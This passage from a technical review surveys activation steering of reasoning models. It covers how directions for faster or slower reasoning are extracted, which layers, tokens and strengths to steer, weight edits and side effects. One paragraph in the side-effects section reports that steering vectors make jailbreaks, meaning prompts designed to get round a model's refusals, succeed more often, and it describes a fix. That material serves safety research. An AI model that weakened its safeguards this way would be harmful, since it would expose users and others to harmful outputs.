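In the last column, the average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. The first numbers are now each either 4 or −4, so their variance is 16. The variance of the second numbers is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

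More generally, when the reversed differences average to zero, their variance along any direction is

(average difference along it)² + variance of the unreversed differences along it.

The first term is the shared shift from slow to fast, and the second is the variation between pairs. PCA picks the direction that maximizes their sum, which is close to the difference of means if the shared shift is large compared with the variation.

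The two methods give different directions when the variation is larger. Suppose the four differences were (4, 6), (4, −6), (4, 5) and (4, −5). Their average is still (4, 0), and the variance along the speed axis after the reversal is still 16. But the variance along the second axis is (36 + 36 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 30.5, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the difference of means. Step 6 couldn't determine its sign, because the four pairs' scores along it (6, −6, 5 and −5) average to zero.

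The test on held-out pairs would reveal this failure, because the component (0, 1) classifies only half of the differences correctly. Lin and colleagues classified nearly 100% correctly in later layers, which rules out a disagreement this severe. Their component probably points in roughly the same direction as the difference of means.

### Principal component or difference of means?

Lin and colleagues took the reversal from Zou and colleagues, who flip the sign of every second difference. Zou and colleagues also describe first scaling the differences to the same length, so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate. They like PCA because it can find a direction without labels, which helps when nobody knows which text in a pair has more of the property. This matters much less for reasoning speed, because the researchers produced the fast and slow responses themselves.

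The difference of means has a simple mathematical justification, which Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, state as a theorem. Suppose the aim is to add one fixed vector *v* to every slow state so that it lands as close as possible to its fast partner. If *d* is the difference for a pair and *m* is the average difference, then

average of ‖*d* − *v*‖² = average of ‖*d* − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − *v*‖².

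The first term on the right doesn't depend on *v*, and the second is zero only when *v* = *m*, so the difference of means is the best choice by this criterion. But the criterion only concerns distances between hidden states, and an optimal vector could still change behaviour badly or change too many things at once.

Im and Li also compared the methods by steering Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. The difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven, for instance 90% on refusal compared with 64% for PCA of the differences. In open-ended answers, it had the largest effect on four behaviours, and a vector from a trained classifier had the largest effect on the other three.

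These results may understate how well the PCA that Lin and colleagues use works. Im and Li's formula omits the reversal, and they point out that their PCA gives no direction when all the differences are identical. With the reversal, identical differences would give exactly the right direction. Their experiments also don't include reasoning speed.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions of PCA. One uses the raw differences. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its states, so every pair contributes half its difference once with each sign. This has the same effect as the reversal but doesn't require splitting the pairs into two groups.

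Without a direct comparison on reasoning speed, the difference of means seems the better default. Its sign needs no correction, and large unrelated variation between pairs can't make it perpendicular to the shared shift. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also uses it because it is simpler and well supported.

### Verbose against concise solutions

Researchers have tried many other contrasts for controlling reasoning, including paragraphs that begin with "Wait" versus other paragraphs, easy versus hard questions, and original versus edited explanations. Two others resemble Lin and colleagues' contrast because they compare long and short responses to the same question.

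Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used only 50 questions per dataset. For each question, the model being steered wrote a verbose solution as it normally would, and GPT-4o wrote a concise one under instructions to use mathematics and as little English as possible. The researchers ran the steered model on the question plus each complete solution, read the hidden state of the last token at one layer, and averaged the concise-minus-verbose differences.

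The vector shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on MATH-500 from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy stayed about the same (88.8% without steering and 89.0% with it). The largest reduction, 67%, was on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model.

It is less clear what the vector encodes. The two solutions differ in author as well as length, and GPT-4o's text may be unlike what the other model would generate. In one example pair, the verbose solution has 603 tokens and ends by closing the thinking block, while the concise one has 251 tokens and ends with the final answer. Their last tokens therefore have very different positions and different text just before them. GPT-4o may also have solved some problems that the other model got wrong.

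Azizi and colleagues support their interpretation with a two-dimensional plot in which the hidden states of verbose and concise solutions form separate groups. But a difference in authorship or position could produce the same separation.

The vectors from MATH-500 and GSM8K had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Each vector worked nearly as well on the other dataset. With the GSM8K vector, the 7-billion-parameter model used 1,631 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 88.8%. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't depend on the particular problems. It doesn't rule out that the vector partly reflects GPT-4o's writing style, because GPT-4o wrote the concise solutions for both datasets.

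In the published version of the paper, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) learn the vector by optimisation from 100 pairs instead of taking an average as before. The objective contrasts the verbose and concise texts after adjusting for their length, and a second condition limits how far the vector may shift the model's output probabilities. This version cut tokens by up to 69.4% across five benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. The length adjustment should reduce the influence of length itself, but not of other differences between the texts.

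### Short correct against long incorrect answers

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ERRV*, wanted a vector that would make reasoning both shorter and more accurate. They sampled 16 responses to each question and compared the shortest correct one with the longest incorrect one. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each response, rather than using a single token, and then took the difference of means.

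This selection works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they discarded the rest. They sorted the remaining questions into five levels of difficulty by how many of the 16 responses were correct, and sampled from each level.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, adding the vector during generation had quite different effects on the three tests:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
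|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.9% | 76.4% | 955 | 698 |
| MATH-500 | 75.4% | 79.4% | 3,662 | 3,554 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 23.5% | 7,333 | 7,347 |

The vector reduced token use by 27% on the easiest test and barely changed it on the harder two, where accuracy rose instead, so it seems to affect more than speed. Han and colleagues mainly use the vector to produce better responses for the model to learn from during reinforcement learning.

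The contrast deliberately combines length and correctness. This limits its use, because steering with the opposite sign would push the model toward long, wrong reasoning, whereas Lin and colleagues can reverse their vector to get more careful reasoning. Han and colleagues found that their vector maintained or improved accuracy only at positive strengths up to a limit, about 1 for this model and 3 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

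The researchers trained and tested the models with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. If they used the same limit to sample the pairs, some of the longest incorrect responses may have been sound reasoning that was cut off. The vector would then point partly away from unfinished text.

### Unwanted differences and how to find them

Neither PCA nor the difference of means can remove a property that differs in the same way in every pair. Suppose the differences in the two-number example were (4, 3), (4, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 1), so that the fast texts always score higher on the unrelated property. The difference of means is (4, 2), which is 27 degrees from the speed axis, and PCA with the reversal gives a direction 28 degrees from it.

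The three contrasts differ in which properties could cause such a tilt.

| Property | Lin and colleagues | Azizi and colleagues (2025) | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same | Same | Same |
| Correctness | Same | May differ | Always differs |
| Token position | Nearly the same | Differs | Differs |
| Opening word | Differs | May differ | May differ |
| Author | Same | Differs | Same |

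Pairing fast and slow responses by question keeps differences in topic out of the extracted direction. Without such pairing, the direction can partly capture topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this by building vectors for ten concepts from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the score of a vector based on averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849.

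Removing the topic from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583. This operation, called projection, replaces *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*, where *u* is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction. In the example above, projecting out (0, 1) turns (4, 2) into (4, 0). Finding *u* is difficult, and projection also removes any part of the wanted property that lies along *u*.

Even with perfect pairing, a vector extracted from mathematics problems might work only on mathematics. Lin and colleagues' vector also changed the length of reasoning about biology, physics and chemistry on GPQA Diamond, which is evidence that it isn't limited in this way.

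A vector computed by contrasting correct and incorrect answers can pick up whatever the incorrect answers happen to share. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the incorrect answers are concentrated on one label, the vector from incorrect to correct answers mostly encodes the difference between the two labels. Adding it then pushes the model toward the label more common among the correct answers, which may have little to do with reasoning. PCA had the same weakness. Among other remedies, the paper suggests balancing the labels among correct and incorrect answers and testing whether the vector still helps with a different rule of logic.

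Most mathematics problems have no small set of labels, so Han and colleagues' vector is less exposed to this error. One could compute two simpler vectors from the same samples, one from short and long responses that are all correct, and the other from correct and incorrect responses of similar length. The cosine similarity of each with the original vector would show whether length or correctness dominates.

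A researcher can estimate the effect of position by cutting the same slow response at two lengths and subtracting the states. If the difference is similar to the steering vector, the steering vector probably partly reflects position or the stage of the reasoning. To separate style from authorship in Azizi and colleagues' contrast, a researcher could have GPT-4o write the verbose solutions as well.

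The main weakness of Lin and colleagues' recipe is that their fast texts start with "To" and their slow texts usually don't, so the direction may partly encode the opening word. Extracting the direction from a later token doesn't completely solve this, because each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, including the first. The first-token vector also changed the length of reasoning in their own test, so information about the opening is enough to produce part of the effect.

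A better test would use several ordinary responses to each question and pair a short one with a long one that starts with the same word. If these pairs gave a similar vector, the opening word couldn't be the main source of the direction.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses two more general checks. It recomputes the difference for each pair and compares their average direction with the stored vector. It also accepts a set of prompts only if steering changes the intended behaviour, and does so at least 1.5 times as much as it changes any other behaviour. For reasoning speed, such a test could compare the vector's effect on the number of tokens with its effect on the model's confidence, language or willingness to refuse. High accuracy on held-out pairs can't replace this test, because a vector that detects only the word "To" could also classify nearly all of Lin and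 colleagues' pairs correctly.

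## Applying the direction: layer, timing and strength

Using a steering vector requires choosing which layers and tokens to add it to, and how strongly. These choices depend on each other. A strength that works at a single layer or token can make the text incoherent when applied at many.

### Which layers

Lin and colleagues extracted a vector for every layer but steered only some layers. They first selected the layers where the vector classified the held-out pairs almost perfectly, which were mostly near the end of the network. Of these, they kept the layers where steering had stable effects on length and accuracy on MATH problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this left layers 19 to 27 of 28. To keep output probabilities stable, they never steered a model's last layer.

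*CircuitSteer* (2026) argues for steering several layers in a row, since later layers can compensate for a single change and adding a vector at each of them maintains the shift.

Neighbouring layers can respond differently to steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors for single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at the surrounding layers. The cause was a normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the hidden state and limits the vector's effect. A vector trained for the position just after this step closed most of the performance gap.

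The best depth also varies between models, so researchers can't simply reuse a layer number from another model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. The best layers were between 11 and 16 of 32 in three of the models, but between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Which tokens

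Lin and colleagues add the vector at every token of the response, and they credit part of their results to this fine-grained control. A program could instead steer only at paragraph breaks, where the next reasoning step begins. Budget guidance makes its changes only at these points.

If the program added the vector only at paragraph breaks, and paragraphs averaged 50 tokens, it would add the vector about 80 times in a 4,000-token thinking block instead of 4,000 times. Each addition could still influence the whole paragraph, because later tokens draw information from the steered state. This schedule might change what kind of step comes next without disturbing the calculation inside a step. Lin and colleagues didn't test it, so it is unclear how much of the effect on length would remain.

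Changing which tokens are steered also requires a new strength. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared its method with several others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, all the methods did about equally well. When they steered every token, the other methods' best settings no longer worked, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses.

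Adding the same vector at every token is cruder than giving the model an instruction in the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much such an instruction changes the hidden states of later tokens. The size of the change varied a lot between tokens, and in some layers the hidden states changed almost only at the first few tokens of the question.

### How strongly

Papers report strength as a single number, but they multiply it by vectors of different lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

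Lin and colleagues multiply the strength by a principal component, which normally has length 1, so a strength of 8 adds a vector of length 8 at every steered layer. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, multiply the strength by the unnormalized difference between the average states of long and short reasoning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the vector to a fraction of the current hidden state's length.

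Suppose a hidden state has length 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, and the raw difference has lengths 20 and 60 at those layers. The brackets show the added length as a share of the hidden state's length.

| Rule | Strength | Added at the early layer | Added at the late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 8 | 8 (16%) | 8 (4%) |
| Multiple of the raw difference | 0.08 | 1.6 (3.2%) | 4.8 (2.4%) |
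| Fraction of the current state | 0.1 | 5 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

At the late layer, a strength of 0.1 under the last rule changes the state 2.5 times as much as a strength of 8 under the first rule. At the early layer, the strength of 8 under the first rule causes the larger change.

Real models show such differences in length. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that hidden states in Gemma 2 2B grow longer with depth, and that large steering strengths did the most damage at early layers, where the states are shorter. Hidden states also tend to be longer in larger models, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), so the same raw strength can be a weaker intervention in a larger model.

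To make strengths comparable, Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an unsteered state at that layer. The table shows this kind of ratio as a percentage in brackets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also sets the strength using an average length, taken over the examples without the property. Using the average rather than the current state's length makes little difference if all states at a layer have similar lengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that they generally do in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much less so in Gemma models.

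Even these percentages don't account for the number of steered layers. Lin and colleagues add a vector at nine layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. If all nine vectors pointed the same way and the layers in between changed nothing, a strength of 4 would add a total length of 36.

### Why too much strength breaks the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each token *z* gets a score *M*(*z*), which is its average log-probability after texts with the desired property minus its average log-probability after texts without it. In this model, steering with a difference of means gives

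P(*z*, steered) ∝ P(*z*) × e^(α*M*(*z*)).

As the steering strength α increases, a token becomes more likely only while its score is above the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability to high-scoring tokens, which raises this average above one token's score after another. Most tokens therefore become more likely at first and then less likely.

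In the following example, three tokens have scores of 0, 1 and 2 for fast reasoning.

| Strength toward fast | "Wait" (score 0) | "So" (score 1) | "Therefore" (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% |

A moderate strength makes both "So" and "Therefore" more likely. At strength 4, the model would write "Therefore" almost every time, even where it makes no sense. The simplified model treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, which isn't realistic for reasoning speed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also checked their predictions on eleven language models. The strength at which the peak occurs depends on the text so far, so no single strength is best everywhere.

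Steering may also break text because adding a vector usually makes the hidden state longer than normal, but this seems to matter less. *A Geometric Account* shrank each steered state back to its original length and found very similar behaviour at all strengths.

One can also set the strength by limiting how much the output changes. Azizi and colleagues calculate the largest strength that keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, below a chosen limit. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, lowering the probability of "Wait" from 73% to 65% gives a divergence of 0.015, and lowering it to 18% gives 0.72. This method automatically adjusts the strength to the vector and the model, but someone still has to choose the limit.

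### Constant steering on four models

Lin and colleagues tested their vectors on four reasoning models, using MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. They tried the same seven strengths on every model, kept the strength constant throughout each response, and sampled eight responses per question with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unsteered model, in percentage points averaged over the four tests, with the change in average tokens in brackets.

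| Model | Toward slow, strength 4 | Toward fast, strength 4 | Toward fast, strength 8 | Toward fast, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.7 (+21%) | −1.1 (−15%) | −2.3 (−33%) | −11.2 (−60%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +2.0 (+32%) | −3.3 (−26%) | −6.7 (−47%) | −24.9 (−82%) |
| QwQ-32B | +1.0 (+10%) | −0.2 (−11%) | −1.3 (−16%) | −3.4 (−24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.2 (+8%) | −1.4 (−6%) | −2.1 (−12%) | −3.1 (−19%) |

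Steering toward slow reasoning raised accuracy by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 points at strengths 2, 4 and 6, averaged over all models and tests. One model's gain on one test could be noise, especially on AIME. But at strength 6, accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and test, which would be very unlikely by chance. Steering at strength 4 increased token use by about 17%.

Steering toward slow reasoning was a better way to prolong reasoning than adding "Wait". When Lin and colleagues appended "Wait" three times to the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on GPQA Diamond, the average length nearly tripled and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Steering at strength 4 used only 25% more tokens than the unsteered model and raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

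Steering toward fast reasoning lowered average accuracy in every model. At low strengths, the loss was often small compared with the reduction in tokens. QwQ-32B, for example, used 11% fewer tokens at strength 4 and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. At strength 16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on AIME fell from 69.2% to 21.7%.

The same strength affected the models very differently, as expected with a vector of fixed length. Part of the difference may be due to the number of layers steered, since Lin and colleagues steered 15 of the 64 layers in QwQ-32B and 20 of the 64 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They suggest that more precise control may require a way to set the strength that works across models.

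The effect also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. Steering Qwen3-8B toward fast thinking at strength 16 lowered its score by less than 2 percentage points on each of the three question sets, but by 9 points on LiveCodeBench, from 66.5% to 57.5%.

### The comparison with forced stopping

Lin and colleagues compared budget forcing, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer, with steering toward fast reasoning. At equal length, steering was more accurate by 8.2 points at strength 4 and 11.4 points at strength 16.

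They matched the lengths separately for each question. If the steered responses to a question averaged 3,000 tokens, the unsteered model could use at most 3,000. A program then inserted "Final Answer" and the start of an answer box, and the model had ten tokens to complete it. Matching by question helps the baseline because it allows more reasoning on harder questions.

The ten-token limit leaves enough room for a letter on GPQA Diamond or a whole number on AIME, but not for some of the longer expressions on MATH-500. The model would get these wrong even if it had already worked them out. The limit also leaves no room to finish a calculation that the cap interrupted.

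Lin and colleagues left coding out of this comparison because a program doesn't fit in ten tokens. The advantage of 8.2 to 11.4 points was therefore measured only on mathematics and science questions, and not on the coding test, where fast steering hurt Qwen3-8B most.

Budget forcing is also a weak baseline, since budget guidance beat it too, at similar lengths and with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The steering and budget guidance studies used different settings, so their results don't show which method is better. But they suggest that much of steering's advantage over budget forcing comes from letting the model finish its reasoning, which other methods can also do.

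### Layers that control the length of thinking

Lin and colleagues chose late layers, but a later study of the same 7-billion-parameter model found the strongest control in earlier ones. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens inside the model before it writes "Wait", using the logit lens. This method applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest if the network ended there.

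They divided most of the network into three groups of layers:

- In layers 8 to 15, the hidden states encode how much thinking the prompt asks for. The researchers ran 200 GSM8K problems with a request for either detailed or concise reasoning and subtracted the resulting states. Toward the end of this group, the logit lens turned the difference into words such as "detailed" and "extensive", or "concise" and "shorter" in the opposite direction.
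- In layers 16 to 21, just before the model writes "Wait", connecting words become likely. Some signal a turn ("but", "however") and others a conclusion ("so", "therefore").
- In layers 22 to 27, "Wait" itself and similar words become likely.

Du and colleagues then steered layers 8 to 15 with the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Steering toward more thinking made turning words more likely relative to concluding words in the next group of layers, and raised the probability of "Wait" in the last group. Steering toward less thinking did the opposite. They found the same pattern with "Hmm" instead of "Wait", and with medical questions.

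Steering these layers also changed the length of the thinking almost linearly with steering strength. Steering other groups of similar size had weaker effects. Very high strengths broke the model's language, and adding neighbouring layers to the group sometimes did too. In a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the corresponding group was layers 11 to 22 of 36.

Du and colleagues measured response length and broken language in this test, but not accuracy. Their results show where length is easiest to control, which may not be where steering best preserves the model's ability to solve problems.

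The two studies also used different vectors. Du and colleagues' vector comes from instructions about how much to think, which the model must process before it starts reasoning. Lin and colleagues' vector comes from reasoning already under way, so it may encode more about the style of the next words, which takes shape in later layers. Applying each vector to both groups of layers, and measuring accuracy as well as length, would show whether the choice of layers or of vector matters more.

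### Writing the change into the weights

*ThinkEdit* addresses underthinking. Sun, Yan and Weng noticed that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models sometimes think very briefly and then get easy questions wrong. They looked for a direction behind this behaviour and changed the models' weights so that they write less along that direction.

The direction comes from responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems. One group of responses had more than 1,000 thinking tokens, and the other had fewer than 100. Each response's hidden states were averaged over its thinking tokens, and the direction at each layer is the difference between the two groups' means. The long and short responses were not paired by question, so the direction may partly reflect which problems are hard.

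The researchers first used the direction for ordinary steering at all layers, with strengths up to 0.08. Steering toward short reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models on GSM8K and on the hardest MATH problems. Steering toward long reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy by about 10 points in the 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 10 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it had no consistent benefit on the hard MATH problems. When they steered one layer at a time, steering the middle layers changed reasoning length the most, which fits Du and colleagues' findings better than Lin and colleagues' choice of late layers.

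Sun, Yan and Weng then looked for the parts of the model that push toward short reasoning. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier tokens and add a vector to the hidden state. The researchers measured how far each head's average contribution on short responses pointed toward short reasoning, and selected the top 2% of heads. They changed the output weights *W* of each selected head to

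*W*(*I* − *uu*ᵀ),

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and *u* is a vector of length 1 toward short reasoning. If *u* is (1, 0) and a head would have added (3, 1), the edited head adds (0, 1).

Steering adds the same vector regardless of the input, but this edit has a large effect only when a selected head's output would have had a large component along the direction. The edit also removes contributions toward long reasoning, since a head that would have added (−3, 1) now adds (0, 1) as well. It changes 0.1% of the model's parameters and needs no extra program during generation, but users can't adjust its strength.

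The results below are averages over ten runs. The last column covers the 5% of responses with the shortest reasoning.

| Distilled model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, shortest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 91.5% → 91.8% | 86.4% → 89.6% |
| Llama-8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 87.3% → 87.6% | 82.0% → 92.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 82.2% → 82.7% | 82.4% → 92.8% |

The gains are largest on GSM8K, the dataset the direction came from, and small on MATH-500 overall. The gains in the last column are larger, but they compare the shortest 5% of responses before and after the edit, which can be responses to different questions. The average length of these shortest responses rose from 160 to 305 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model. Average length over all responses changed by only 3.5%, 3.6% and −6.7% in the three models, so the edit mostly lengthened very short reasoning.

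Across five mathematics tests and three models, accuracy rose by 2.4 points on average. Almost half of this comes from one result, an 18-point gain by the smallest model on elementary multiple-choice questions. The unedited model sometimes wrote out the answer instead of choosing an option, so part of that gain comes from following the format better. Without this result, the average gain is 1.3 points.

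### Predicting whether a vector will work

Trying every layer and strength on a reasoning model takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which vectors will fail. The contrast pairs give some indication. Using 36 datasets on Llama 2, Braun measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final steering vector. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way.

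Collecting more pairs helps only up to a point. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Lin and colleagues used 4,000 pairs, so too little data is unlikely to be the main weakness of their vectors.

Choosing the layer where a classifier best separates the two groups is riskier, because a layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use in that form. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that classifiers trained on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states were over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Lin and colleagues were right to add a second check based on the effects of steering.

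Billa instead uses the logit lens to score how often a layer's hidden state already favours the correct next token. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the highest score at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. A score below 0.05 at every layer meant ordinary steering would have almost no effect. The score also helped choose a layer. Steering Gemma-2-2B from London to Paris at layer 22 made it complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering the middle layer did nothing.

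The test covers only single-token answers. In these tasks, the score was zero for roughly the first three-quarters of the network, so using it to choose layers for controlling reasoning length would favour late ones. Yet Du and colleagues got the best control from layers 8 to 15 of 28. The difference may arise because no single token represents "long reasoning". A vector for length can work by influencing many later word choices, without pointing toward any one of them in the layer where it is added.

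*Steer Like the LLM* offers another clue about which layer to steer. In 8 of 9 cases, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen was the last one where a prompt instruction strongly changed the hidden states, or the one after it. Those cases involved personality traits, but the same measurement would be easy to make with "be concise".

### Side effects

A vector can reliably change the intended behaviour and still damage other abilities. Raj looked for the strongest steering that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The search covered 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. Raj chose the settings on one set of questions, then measured the behaviour and the three test scores on new ones.

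| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the 1-point limit came from lost abilities, since the behaviour still changed as intended in 23 of the 24 cases. The lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit, so some settings may have failed only because the tests were too small. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviours, which shows that the vector's direction matters and not just its length.

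Abilities outside the three tests suffered more. With the settings for a 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. However, each measurement used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. A loss in multi-step arithmetic matters particularly for reasoning models, and a multiple-choice knowledge test could miss it.

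Raj also had the models write free-form answers, which another model scored. Steering for and against sycophancy worked as intended. Steering toward refusal didn't increase refusals, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. A reasoning model writes far more than a multiple-choice answer, so such problems could be more common when steering continues through a whole thinking block.

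Steering usually reduces factual accuracy less than it reduces resistance to harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested several models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Most scores changed by less than 5 points, though the largest change was 12.3. The same vectors made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed more often. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also found that steering made jailbreaks more successful, for every type of jailbreak and every steered behaviour it tested.

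That second study also developed a way to remove the part of a vector that weakens safety. In the three models tested, this correction reduced the jailbreak success rate to the unsteered level or below, and scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following mostly stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors. However, these experiments steered behaviours other than reasoning speed, and Lin and colleagues tested reasoning speed only on mathematics, science and coding. A vector toward fast reasoning would therefore need its own test on harmful requests, particularly if the model normally uses its thinking block to consider whether to refuse.

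## Steering single reasoning habits such as checking and backtracking

A vector toward fast reasoning reduces planning, checking and changes of approach together. A user might want to reduce only one of these, such as by stopping a model from trying a fourth method while still letting it check its arithmetic. Researchers have therefore looked for a separate direction for each habit. They first have to find where the habit occurs in the text, and most search for words such as "wait". Because of this, the resulting vector might reduce checking, or it might only remove the words that signal a check.

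### A vector for each behaviour

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. Three of DeepSeek's distilled models worked on the tasks, and GPT-4o divided their reasoning into labelled passages. One task was a riddle about something that contains cities, forests and rivers, but none of the houses, trees or water that belong to them. GPT-4o labelled "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings" as testing an example, "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty, and a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

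The researchers made vectors for these three behaviours and for adding outside knowledge. They left out deduction and restating the task because ordinary chat models spend about the same share of their text on these as reasoning models do. Each vector is the mean hidden state over passages with the behaviour minus the mean over the whole dataset. The passages include the token just before the behaviour starts, where the model is about to switch to it. The researchers scaled each vector to the length of the average hidden state at its layer. They did not match the passages by question or position, so if backtracking tends to occur late in a response or on hard tasks, its vector may partly encode that.

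The researchers chose the layer with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of adding a vector without running the model again for every layer. The estimate is the dot product of the vector and a gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each number in the hidden state. The estimates were highest in the middle of the network, at layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layers 24 to 29 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers ignored some early layers where the vectors closely resembled those of individual tokens.

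On 50 new tasks, adding a vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of tokens showing that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. The test did not measure accuracy. Most of the vectors pointed in quite different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, so subtracting one may also affect the other.

GPT-4o labels passages by their meaning, so it can recognise backtracking that doesn't start with "wait". This makes the test better than a word count, although Venhoff and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or mislabelled them.

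### Steering toward execution

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used simpler labels and measured accuracy as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate responses to 1,000 MATH training problems and split them into steps at the blank lines.
2. Label a step as a transition if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach". Label it as reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" or "let me check". Label everything else as execution.
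3. Read the hidden state at each step's blank line in one layer. Subtract the average for reflection and transition steps from the average for execution steps.
4. Add the result at every blank line during generation, in the same layer. This was layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models.

Wrong responses contained more reflection and transition steps than correct ones at the same level of difficulty, which motivated the use of steering. The extra checking may have caused the errors, or the model may have checked more because it was stuck. Steering is a better way to separate these explanations because it changes the number of checks on the same questions.

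The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 before and after steering, with average token counts in brackets. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Distilled model | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0% (4,526 → 3,154) | 79.9% → 81.6% (4,021 → 2,976) |
| Qwen-7B | 85.8% → 89.4% (3,389 → 2,661) | 89.7% → 91.3% (3,334 → 2,695) |

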